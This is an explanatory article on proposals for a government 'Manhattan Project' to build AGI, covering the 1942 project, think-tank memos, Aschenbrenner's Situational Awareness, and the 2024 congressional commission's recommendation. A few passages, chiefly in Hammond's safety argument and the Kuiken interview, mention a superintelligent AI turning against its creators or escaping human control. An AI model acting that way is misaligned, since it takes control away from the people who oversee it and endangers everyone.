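# Artificial general intelligence as a national-security matter, and the calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

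## What is meant by a "Manhattan Project for AI"?

A "Manhattan Project for AI" usually means a large government-funded or government-led programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before rival states do. The name comes from the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. An advisory commission of the US Congress recommended such a programme in November 2024, with China as the rival. In February 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but the comparison with nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed, as Gibbons observed in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026).

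Writers have also used the phrase to mean a crash programme of safety research, a level of spending, or government control of the existing AI companies, so someone can want a Manhattan Project for AI in one sense and fear it in another.

### The terms

AGI here means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. RAND Europe (2025), the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, uses nearly the same definition but limits it to "economically useful" cognitive work. The 2018 definition from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also requires a high degree of autonomy. A definition that included military uses appeared some two decades earlier. METR's *AGI*, a survey of definitions by an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives it from a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, in which Mark Gubrud described systems that could take over wherever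 "industrial or military operations" would otherwise need a human mind.

These definitions set quite different bars. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in 2023 that already counted the ChatGPT of the day as "emerging" AGI. The congressional commission of 2024 set a far higher bar, with an AGI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", as reported by MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. In *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (CNAS, 2025), a writer at CNAS, a Washington think tank on defence policy, complained that the term has no clear definition and praised the White House for leaving it out of its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The complaint applies especially to proposals for a race, because nobody can say when the race is over without an agreed definition.

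Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is roughly what the commission called AGI. (The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence", in two capitalised words, as its official name for all AI.) *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) explains why the two ideas overlap. A machine with human-level understanding would keep computers' existing advantages, such as speed and vast memory, so it would exceed people at many tasks from the start. It might also improve itself. If AI systems can do AI research, they can help build better systems, which do the research faster still. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that would follow if this loop took hold.

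Some policy analysts propose starting with a system that makes AI research ten times as productive, and they expect full AGI to follow quickly, according to the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*. If they are right, a lead of a few months could grow into a much larger one. If AI does little to speed up its own development, coming second matters far less.

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without repeating the training. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model. In practice, this means specialised chips in large data centres and the electricity to power them. Weights and compute matter to governments because a state can steal weights and deny chips to a rival. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025)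 cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined foreign state without government help.

### The original project

The United States started its atomic bomb programme because it feared that Germany would build a bomb. The US Army created the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, and General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took command the following month. Most of the work he oversaw was heavy industry. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, and reactors at Hanford in Washington state made plutonium. Private firms such as DuPont built and operated much of the equipment under contract. Physicists under J. Robert Oppenheimer designed the weapons at Los Alamos in New Mexico. They tested the first one on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

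The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or about $30 billion in today's money, depending on the price index. At its peak in 1944 it employed nearly 130,000 people. Levin and Maas prefer to measure its cost against the economy. At its peak, the project took about 0.4% of American output, as the Apollo moon programme later did. They scaled that share to the 2020 economy and got about $80 billion a year. With American output now above $30 trillion, the same share would be more than $120 billion a year. "Manhattan-scale" funding can therefore mean about $30 billion in total or more than $120 billion a year, depending on the method.

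Groves kept the work secret by dividing it, so that most employees knew only their own task. Harry Truman learned the full story only when he became president in April 1945. The Soviet Union had known about the project well before then. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, passed it information on the bomb's design, and in August 1949 Soviet scientists tested a near copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Historians still disagree about how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union.

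By the end of 1944, an American intelligence mission in Europe had found papers showing that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos, but nearly everyone else stayed. The first test took place more than two months after Germany surrendered.

### Four uses of the phrase

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank close to the American defence world, has made a detailed case for racing to build AGI first. Its memo to the incoming president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025), called for "multiple Manhattan-styled programs" accountable to him, in place of what it considered timid pilot schemes. The stated aim was American dominance "for the next century". It argued that AGI is "not a pure hardware game", so the country could make several attempts at once and raise the odds that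 one succeeds. The White House would immediately set up a six-month steering committee modelled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose scientists had advanced work on radar and the atomic bomb. One of the programmes would put a large AI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge.

Samuel Hammond meant something different in his May 2023 *Politico* essay, *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He worried that a superintelligent machine might quickly start working against its creators, and he reported that many experts on global risk considered uncontrolled AI the most likely way for humanity to wipe itself out. He argued that the response should match the size of the threat.

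He also thought time was short. In a follow-up a week later, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), he cited forecasts from the site Metaculus. Two years earlier, its forecasters had expected a "weak" AGI, able to compete with a typical college graduate on most tasks, around 2040. By the time he wrote, they expected it in 2026, and a stronger version that included robotics about five years later. Superintelligence would follow once such systems could automate AI research.

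Within days of Hammond's essay, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a similar plan called the "San Francisco Project". It would gather the best minds, as Los Alamos did, to work out how to build safe AI, because, the article argued, nobody yet knew how. Hammond and the Special Competitive Studies Project both want urgency and public backing, but the Special Competitive Studies Project fears that another country will finish first, while Hammond fears the AI itself, whoever builds it. In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024), Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, distinguished between a Manhattan Project to advance AI and one to keep its development within guardrails.

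Levin and Maas use the phrase mainly as a measure of effort. They would count a programme as Manhattan-scale if it had ten to a hundred times the resources of existing AGI projects and aimed to finish within a few years, under strategic pressure. A state could quietly support private companies and spread the work across the country, without building a secret site like Los Alamos. For comparison, they put the Human Genome Project at about $400 million a year in 2020 prices, and the construction of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, at about $475 million a year. Each is well under a hundredth of their $80 billion figure.

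Levin and Maas also argue that such spending helps only once a field is ready for it. If the United States had spent 40% of its output on nuclear physics in 1932, they argue, it would probably still have had no bomb in 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosive charges, that separate teams could work on in parallel. Levin and Maas call the equivalent stage for AGI a "runway", when the main theoretical breakthroughs have happened and large-scale engineering can do the rest. A government can misjudge when a field has reached this stage. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something like AGI long before the field was ready.

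In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI research had probably not yet reached the runway, partly because no laboratory had attracted even a few billion dollars a year. They also assumed that only a rich state could pay for a sprint. This is no longer true, since the largest American technology companies now each invest more than 0.4% of US GDP a year. A huge budget therefore no longer distinguishes a government project from a private one.

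The remaining thing a government could add is control of the laboratories. The plainest case for it came in *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, a *Politico* essay by a veteran of a commercial AI laboratory affiliated with Caltech, which Portside republished. The essay called for nationalisation, meaning that the state takes ownership or full control of AI companies, because of the scale of both the risk and the promise. The Special Competitive Studies Project was much more cautious, although it was enthusiastic about putting a general in charge. It listed "the nationalization issue" among matters for the government to clarify and did not ask for a takeover. Someone may therefore support a race with China without supporting public ownership, or support public ownership while caring little about China.

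### AGI as a matter of national security

Armed forces already use AI as a tool to sort intelligence, guide drones and defend computer networks. The policy questions there are how well it works and who is responsible for its use. Treating AGI as a national-security matter makes the technology itself the strategic prize, which raises the questions of who builds it first, who can steal it, and what a state may do to stop others from getting it. Laboratories, chips and model weights become things to protect or attack, even if no soldier ever uses the model.

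A 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project called for the National Security Council to prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others turn into weapons against the United States. Officials who work to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons would take on AGI as well, and export controls would cover source code and training data. The proposals also included international cooperation on AGI security. Scholars of international relations call this general approach securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, whether or not it is one, so that exceptional measures seem justified.

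By 2025 this way of thinking had reached people with no stake in a race. In September the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the original Manhattan Project helped to found, held a forum at the US Capitol on what AGI might mean for national security and global risk. It later published *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of "Day After AGI" exercises run by RAND, in which someone playing the National Security Advisor led participants through an AI development presented as an acute security or economic crisis.

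The official view had been different four years earlier, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence released its final report on 1 March 2021. Congress had set up the commission, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, as vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China, and called the $40 billion they wanted for federal AI research "a modest down payment". The executive summary of the commission's *Final Report* set the armed forces a target of "military AI readiness by 2025" and called for American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's.

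Neither text mentions AGI. They describe a competition over talent, chips, research money and how quickly government adopts AI that already works or soon will. The commissioners warned against easy precedents, writing that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". Schmidt and Work chose Eisenhower's interstate highways as their historical model of public spending.

AGI does appear in the background chapter. In the January 2021 version, NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), the commissioners judged that breakthroughs towards more general AI were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They still thought the country should pursue them as a long-term research goal, with no deadline and no rival to beat. The draft left most AI progress to companies and universities, with government funding to help. The commission had little in common with the later proposals beyond its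 view of China.

Several people from the commission moved on to AGI. Ylli Bajraktari, who had signed the 2021 report's *Letter from the Executive Director*, was writing about a coming "AGI presidency" by 2024. He and colleagues at the Special Competitive Studies Project also wrote in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* (Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues, 2024) that many of their team had followed AGI since their early days at the commission. Schmidt took AGI just as seriously but opposed using the Manhattan Project as a model. In March 2025, he joined Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in warning that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence could backfire, as Nolan reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* (2025).

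## What did the influential essays of 2024 argue?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of linked essays predicting that the United States would start a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Nine months later, Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks warned against such a project. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him. Within three weeks of the essays' publication, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) drew ten lessons from them but warned that they relied on "lots of speculation and projection". Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in his forecasts, because he founded an investment firm based on the same thesis. Fortune (2025) described the firm as a $1.5 billion hedge fund.

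The argument is that if computing power and methods keep improving at their past rates, AI will be able to do AI research by about 2027. Automated researchers will then produce superintelligence within a year or a few years, and whoever has it will gain a decisive military advantage. On this view, American laboratories cannot stop China from stealing their work, so the government will take charge by 2027 or 2028.

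### Counting the orders of magnitude

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with gains from better methods. He counts it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power counts as one OOM, as does a tenfold increase in computing power.

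He compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. GPT-4's training used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs, and he adds 1 to 2 OOMs for better methods. The whole jump therefore took 4.5 to 6 OOMs. He then extends both trends to the end of 2027:

| Source of growth | Trend per year | Four years on trend | His range for 2027 |
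|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 0.5 OOM (about 3 times) | 2 OOMs (100 times) | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Better methods | 0.5 OOM (about 3 times) | 2 OOMs (100 times) | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 1 OOM (10 times) | 4 OOMs (10,000 times) | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

The trends add up to 4 orders of magnitude, one short of his best guess. The gap closes if the count begins in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, because five and a third years at one order of magnitude a year give 5.3. With an increase of 5 orders of magnitude, a laboratory could repeat three months of GPT-4's training in about a minute. He infers that a similar increase in effective compute will bring a similar increase in ability, this time from high-school student to expert. That inference is a judgement by analogy, which the arithmetic alone does not support.

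He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. On SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% on its own and 14% to 23% inside Devin, a program that let it plan and work as an agent. He thought the largest gain would come from letting models think for longer. In 2024 a model could make good use of a few hundred tokens (pieces of words) on a problem. He equated that with a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens with months.

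By AGI he means a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He calls this "strikingly plausible" by 2027 and elsewhere says "we are on course" for it, though he admits that the error bars are large. Laboratories were running out of internet text to train on, and he sees a real chance that progress will stall if they find no way around the shortage.

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by the security-law outlet Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) disputed the premise that AGI is near. He argued that language models match patterns and cannot reason. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten sums right when the numbers had five digits, though a competent high-school student can do such sums. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles designed to be unlike anything in the training data, the best model scored 43% in July 2024, while people averaged 84%. He also noted that models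 invent facts, a problem that *Situational Awareness* mentions once in 165 pages, and argued that internet access would not teach them which facts to trust. He cited a survey in which AI researchers thought work like their own would have an even chance of being automated only by 2060.

Later models weakened the claim that models cannot reason. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, much as Aschenbrenner had expected. Its successor, o3, scored 87.5% on ARC that December, though it used a very large amount of computing power. Aschenbrenner had also predicted that models would soon master GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science on which the best model then scored about 60% and experts in the relevant field about 80%. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of the essay's forecasts updated in August 2026, Dubach lists scores of 88.4%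 for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and estimates that models took about 18 months to master the test.

Another of Kannegieter's points has held up better. Aschenbrenner's example of how to get past the shortage of training text was AlphaGo, which became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself. Kannegieter replied that a game of Go ends in a clear win or loss, while most work has no such score to learn from. Since then, AI has improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

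Programming is also where the essay's timetable looks, if anything, too slow. Aschenbrenner expected agents to start automating software engineering widely in 2027 or 2028. By January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including the Claude models themselves, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That figure covers only programming, and an AI researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running. In December 2026 it was still unclear whether a system could do the whole job by the end of 2027.

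The spending forecasts in *Situational Awareness* were too low. Its chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projected worldwide AI investment of about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion a year by 2027. A Goldman Sachs model puts AI capital spending in 2026 at $765 billion, about 50% more than the chapter projected. The chapter's chip estimate was roughly right. It estimated that manufacturers would ship the equivalent of 5 to 10 million H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, in 2024. If shipments doubled the next year, as the chapter expected investment to do, the two-year total would be 15 to 30 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates the world's total at around 20 million.

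He also expected electricity to become a tighter constraint than chips, a view that Dubach says became the industry consensus. He proposed using natural gas and thought companies could build large gas plants in about two years, but Dubach says the wait for heavy gas turbines has reached six years.

### From automated research to a decisive lead

AI research takes place on computers, so the next step does not require robots or laboratories full of equipment. In the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that by 2027 the available chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred a leading laboratory then employed. Better methods had been adding about half an order of magnitude a year, or five orders of magnitude in a decade. If the automated researchers made a decade's worth of improvements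 in one year, AI would make another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from expert level.

This requires research to go ten times as fast with roughly a million times as much labour. Aschenbrenner considers that conservative, but he takes seriously the objection that researchers need computing power for experiments, and automating them does not create more of it. His friend James Bradbury asked him why, if extra researchers speed things up so much, tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories. Bradbury's answer was that they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics work on other problems and do not know the laboratories' methods, and that automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments through bugs and poor choices.

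Another worry is that the explosion would fizzle out because ideas get harder to find. He answers with a rough calculation. Methods improved about a hundredfold in four years, while the research workforce at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. The process would therefore sustain itself, because another hundredfold improvement would supply a hundred times as much automated labour when only ten times as much was needed. But in this calculation he attributes the whole improvement to people. On his own figures, computing power also grew about a hundredfold every four years, and if that growth drove the discoveries, adding labour alone would achieve much less.

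In his more cautious timetable, AI systems working as engineers would speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. A year later they would automate more than 90% of the work and triple its pace, and in 2028 or 2029 they would make it ten times faster. Anthropic's programming figure fits the first stage, but the share of code written by AI doesn't show how much faster research has become.

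*Situational Awareness* argues in its chapter *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the coalition's 20 to 30 year lead in weapons technology was in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. The essay reasons that superintelligence could produce decades of military advances in a few years, and that a lead of a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast enough. It extends the claim to nuclear deterrence, arguing that better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

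Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had spent decades building the equipment that defeated it. Aschenbrenner's case therefore depends on factories building new weapons as fast as they are invented, or on hacking so powerful that it makes new weapons unnecessary. Nobody can test this part of the forecast yet, because superintelligence does not exist.

He thinks a treaty to limit the race is "fanciful", because either side could break out of it and gain a permanent lead. He wants the democracies to stay well ahead instead, partly so that they can slow down for safety without losing their lead. This recommendation depends on the forecast that a lead would be decisive.

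### Secrets that China could steal

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that China could catch up by building more power plants than the United States and stealing American methods. Its chapter on security describes laboratories where thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. He thought Google DeepMind might be the best protected, but it rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offers some chance against the most capable states.

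He worried less about the theft of GPT-4's weights than about the theft of new training methods, which he considered as valuable as a computer ten or more times larger. Unless security improved, he wrote, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. He recommended data centres with no outside connections, strict vetting, and offices built to the standards for handling classified information. One security expert told him that if companies tried to do this without the government, China could probably still steal the weights.

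Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the theft happened, because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) states that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories, but this is an assessment rather than a documented case. *Implications of the AI security gap* judges that AI companies are still far from able to keep out a determined state. His warning about weak security has therefore held up better than his prediction of a particular theft.

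Chinese developers also had ways to learn besides spying. Aschenbrenner had especially wanted to protect the methods for training models to reason through trial and error. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1 appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model with its weights and a description of its training. Anyone could then read about the approach, whether or not spies had helped DeepSeek develop it.

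### "The Project"

Aschenbrenner's final forecast is that the American government will run the AGI effort itself. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that Washington will become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, after AI helps a novice make a biological weapon, hacks a critical system or gives some other frightening demonstration. He expects a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site by 2027 or 2028, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

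He expects the laboratories to join a venture with the government and the large cloud-computing firms "more-or-less 'voluntarily'", rather than being seized outright by the state. They would work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, but the government would have the final say. He argues that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that competing start-ups would find it hard to slow down together when a system looked unsafe.

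He expects the government to act late but on a huge scale, as it did with Covid in March 2020, when Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP within weeks. The atomic bomb project began in much the same way. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort started more than two years later.

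Aschenbrenner writes that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive," meaning that he is predicting a government AI project, not arguing for one. But he also calls it the only sane option, wants it to start early, and proposes that Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies take part. Countries outside the alliance would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Most of his reasons explain why the government should step in. They support his prediction only if officials accept them in time, and he describes those officials as slow and clumsy.

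The history of other technologies weakens the claim that a government project is inevitable. No modern army could fight without electricity, which its weapons depend on either directly or through the factories that make them. But the United States never ran a Manhattan Project for electricity. Private companies developed and supplied it, and the armed forces bought it like everyone else. Much the same happened with steel and computing. Governments protected military secrets by guarding the last few stages of production, such as the design of a stealth bomber, and left most of the underlying industry open.

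The government controls an unusually large share of the process of making nuclear weapons. Whether the same would be true of AGI depends on how much work it takes to turn a trained model into a useful weapon. Aschenbrenner's own account of unhobbling suggests it could take a lot. Devin's makers multiplied GPT-4's score on SWE-bench by adding their own software, without owning the model. An army could likewise buy access to a commercial model, add secret data and tools, and protect only those additions.

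The comparison with electricity fails if a stolen model could automate AI research by itself. A thief who copied such a model could use it to build everything else, so guarding the final stages would be useless. Much of the disagreement over whether the state must take control is therefore a disagreement about the intelligence explosion.

In December 2026 the leading American AI companies were still separate and privately owned. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until 2028, so it has not failed. Dubach finds that the technical and infrastructure forecasts have largely held up, while most of the political ones are unfulfilled or contradicted by events. The essay might still affect how likely its forecast is to come true, and *Against Aschenbrenner* charges that the essay helps create the danger it describes.

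### Amodei's coalition and Altman's partnership

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spent most of *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) on the good that powerful AI might do, such as curing diseases and reducing poverty. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In a section on peace and governance, he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly, secure its supply chain and keep advanced chips from adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it.

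Amodei's plan resembles Aschenbrenner's in its hope for a democratic lead and its offer to other countries. But Amodei's coalition is an alliance of states in which the companies could keep competing, and he did not ask the American laboratories to merge or the government to run them. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against America's security interests, whatever one's politics. A critic in *Current Affairs* objected to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, especially when the United States was using force abroad.

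In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for a larger role for government than he had before. He explained that Anthropic had first favoured transparency rules because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. As Ryan (2026) summarises in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Amodei now wanted outside testers to examine the most powerful models and governments to be able to block or withdraw those that posed unacceptable risks. Companies would still build the models under this proposal.

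Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024 whether the future would belong to AI that the United States and its allies shared widely or to AI that authoritarian governments used to strengthen their power. In an interview with Axios (2024), he called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" and complained that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough.

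Altman's requests were closer to an industrial policy than to a Manhattan Project. According to the extracts in Lockwood, *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* proposed that AI companies strengthen their security with government help, that public-private partnerships build data centres and power supplies, and that the country adopt a clear policy on AI trade. The companies would keep their models and continue to make the decisions about them. GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, saw a general assumption that the industry could regulate itself. OpenAI would have been among the main beneficiaries of the infrastructure that Altman wanted the government to support.

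### Readers in Washington

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had spent two years at OpenAI, told Fortune that *Situational Awareness* struck him as the document that "some general or national security person" would read and then demand action. In September 2024, Ivanka Trump, whose father was then running for president, recommended the essay on social media. Aaronson was guessing about future readers, and Ivanka Trump held no office, so both are weak evidence of what officials were reading.

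*America's Superintelligence Project* credits the essay with making the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence mainstream. The congressional commission recommended its own version five months after the essay appeared, so the essay may have influenced it. But *America's Superintelligence Project* also says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years, and the commissioners could have heard of it from them.

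## What did the congressional commission recommend, and on what evidence?

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) published its call for a Manhattan Project for AI on 19 November 2024. The commission can only advise. Congress created the USCC in October 2000, around the time lawmakers approved permanent normal trade relations with China, to report every year on how that trade affects American security. The Democratic and Republican leaders of the House and Senate choose its members. In late 2026, according to the USCC's *Commission Members*, they included former congressional staff, former Pentagon and Commerce Department officials, a professor of global affairs and the head of a firm that surveys the Chinese economy.

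The AGI proposal came from Michael Kuiken, who spent nearly 23 years as a Senate staffer and is now the commission's vice chair. He also advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, which has its own plan for racing to AGI, and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, which could win contracts under such a programme. He may not have held either advisory role in 2024.

Congress sometimes follows the commission's advice. A 2018 law on foreign investment adopted many of the commission's 2017 recommendations. In 2024 all 12 commissioners, from both parties, approved the annual report, which made 32 recommendations. They placed AGI first among the ten they considered most important.

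### The recommendation

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. It would also direct the defence secretary to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", so that suppliers put the project ahead of other customers.

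Congress usually provides money one year at a time, so a company that builds something expensive for the government may lose its customer in the next budget. A multiyear contract commits the government to several years of purchases and usually requires it to pay the company if it cancels. The Navy buys submarines this way. Data centres also take years to build and to pay for themselves, so multiyear contracts suit them.

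The commission did not propose a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the programme. It also set no safety conditions, such as tests a model must pass before the project trains a larger one. When Axios asked Kuiken in February 2025 what the project would involve, he said it would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". On the danger of losing control of AGI, he said there were "definitely risks along the way" and that the country would have to confront them.

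Kuiken pointed out that the original Manhattan Project also relied on contracts with industry. But the government owned the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the uranium and plutonium they produced. The commissioners did not say whether "acquiring" AGI meant that the government would own it or buy access to a company's model.

The commissioners also set two different standards for AGI. They defined it as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then added that these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (Some news reports quoted "surpass" as "usurp".) A system could meet the first standard years before the second.

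### What a DX rating would change

The DX rating, the most concrete part of the proposal, is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first. Most defence orders carry the lower rating, DO, which gives them priority over ordinary commercial orders. DX orders take priority over DO orders as well. The Pentagon gives DX status to only a few programmes at a time. In 2007 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, gave it to a programme for armoured vehicles that could survive roadside bombs in Iraq, so that their makers could get steel and tyres before other buyers.

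Suppose a government AGI project placed a DX-rated order with Nvidia for 100,000 chips. With a few exceptions, Nvidia would have to accept it. Nvidia would have to delay shipments to customers such as Microsoft or Meta if it could not otherwise deliver on time, and the law would protect it from those customers' claims over the delay. It would also pass the rating on to its American suppliers, who would have to prioritize parts for this order. The government would pay the normal price.

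The rating would change who gets chips first, but it would not increase the supply. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and the United States cannot use the act to change their production schedules because the rating has no legal force abroad. The government could only make Nvidia redirect the chips it receives.

American makers of transformers and gas turbines would also have to serve the project first. This could matter more than priority for chips, given the long wait for heavy gas turbines. Other buyers, such as a utility replacing an old transformer, would wait longer. The defence secretary's rating would not force a power company to supply a data centre, because electricity comes under separate Energy Department rules.

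The commission's wording is unusually broad. The Pentagon normally gives a DX rating, the top priority rating, to a programme, and orders for that programme then carry it. "Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could include almost any chip, cable or cooling pump. AI orders would rank level with orders for nuclear-missile submarines and ahead of those for most other weapons. If nearly every AI order had the top rating, the rating would do little to help one AI project get ahead of another.

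A narrower rating would favour particular companies. An AI laboratory with a government contract could use the rating when buying equipment for the project, so officials who chose the contractor would also decide which company got scarce chips first. The commissioners did not say how officials should choose the contractor.

### The evidence that China was racing

On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised its evidence in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in the sections that recommended racing to build it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely concluded that the report contained no evidence for this, though he did not claim it was false.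 He argued that the report described China's wish to lead the world in AI, which a country can pursue without trying to build AGI.

The commission's account of its work that year gives little support to Helberg's statement. The report's introduction mentions AI once, in a list of industries that China wants to dominate, alongside aviation and advanced batteries. The commissioners held six public hearings with 59 witnesses. One hearing was about current and emerging technologies, but none had AI or AGI in its title. The commissioners made fact-finding trips to Taiwan and Japan, but not to China. They also received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a classified annex, so they may have known more than they published.

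Kuiken's defence of the proposal suggests that secret intelligence did not prompt it. He told Axios that he had urged his fellow commissioners to assume they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was. He said they should not rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them "suddenly, one day" that China was further ahead than anyone had thought, and he wanted the country to act before such a warning came.

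American intelligence has both underestimated and overestimated Soviet weapons. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. Lovely prefers the example of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. New intelligence showed that the Soviets had four, while the Americans had dozens, but by then the fear had helped to justify a large military build-up.

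The surprise Soviet atomic test of 1949 is a good reason to prepare for the possibility that China is ahead. It does not show that China is racing, which Helberg stated as fact and Kuiken treated as something to assume. If that assumption alone is enough to justify the proposal, no finding about China could count against the proposal.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model three months after the commission's cut-off date for information. The release gave some support to Kuiken's warning about surprises, because a Chinese company had come close to the best American models despite limits on the chips it could buy, but it was not evidence of a state programme to build AGI. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was helpful because the administration was considering tighter export controls, which do not require a Manhattan Project.

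Lovely also found basic technical errors in the report. It referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI as a model when it is a company. These errors suggest that the commission had little AI expertise to draw on when it made AGI its first recommendation, though they have no bearing on China's intentions.

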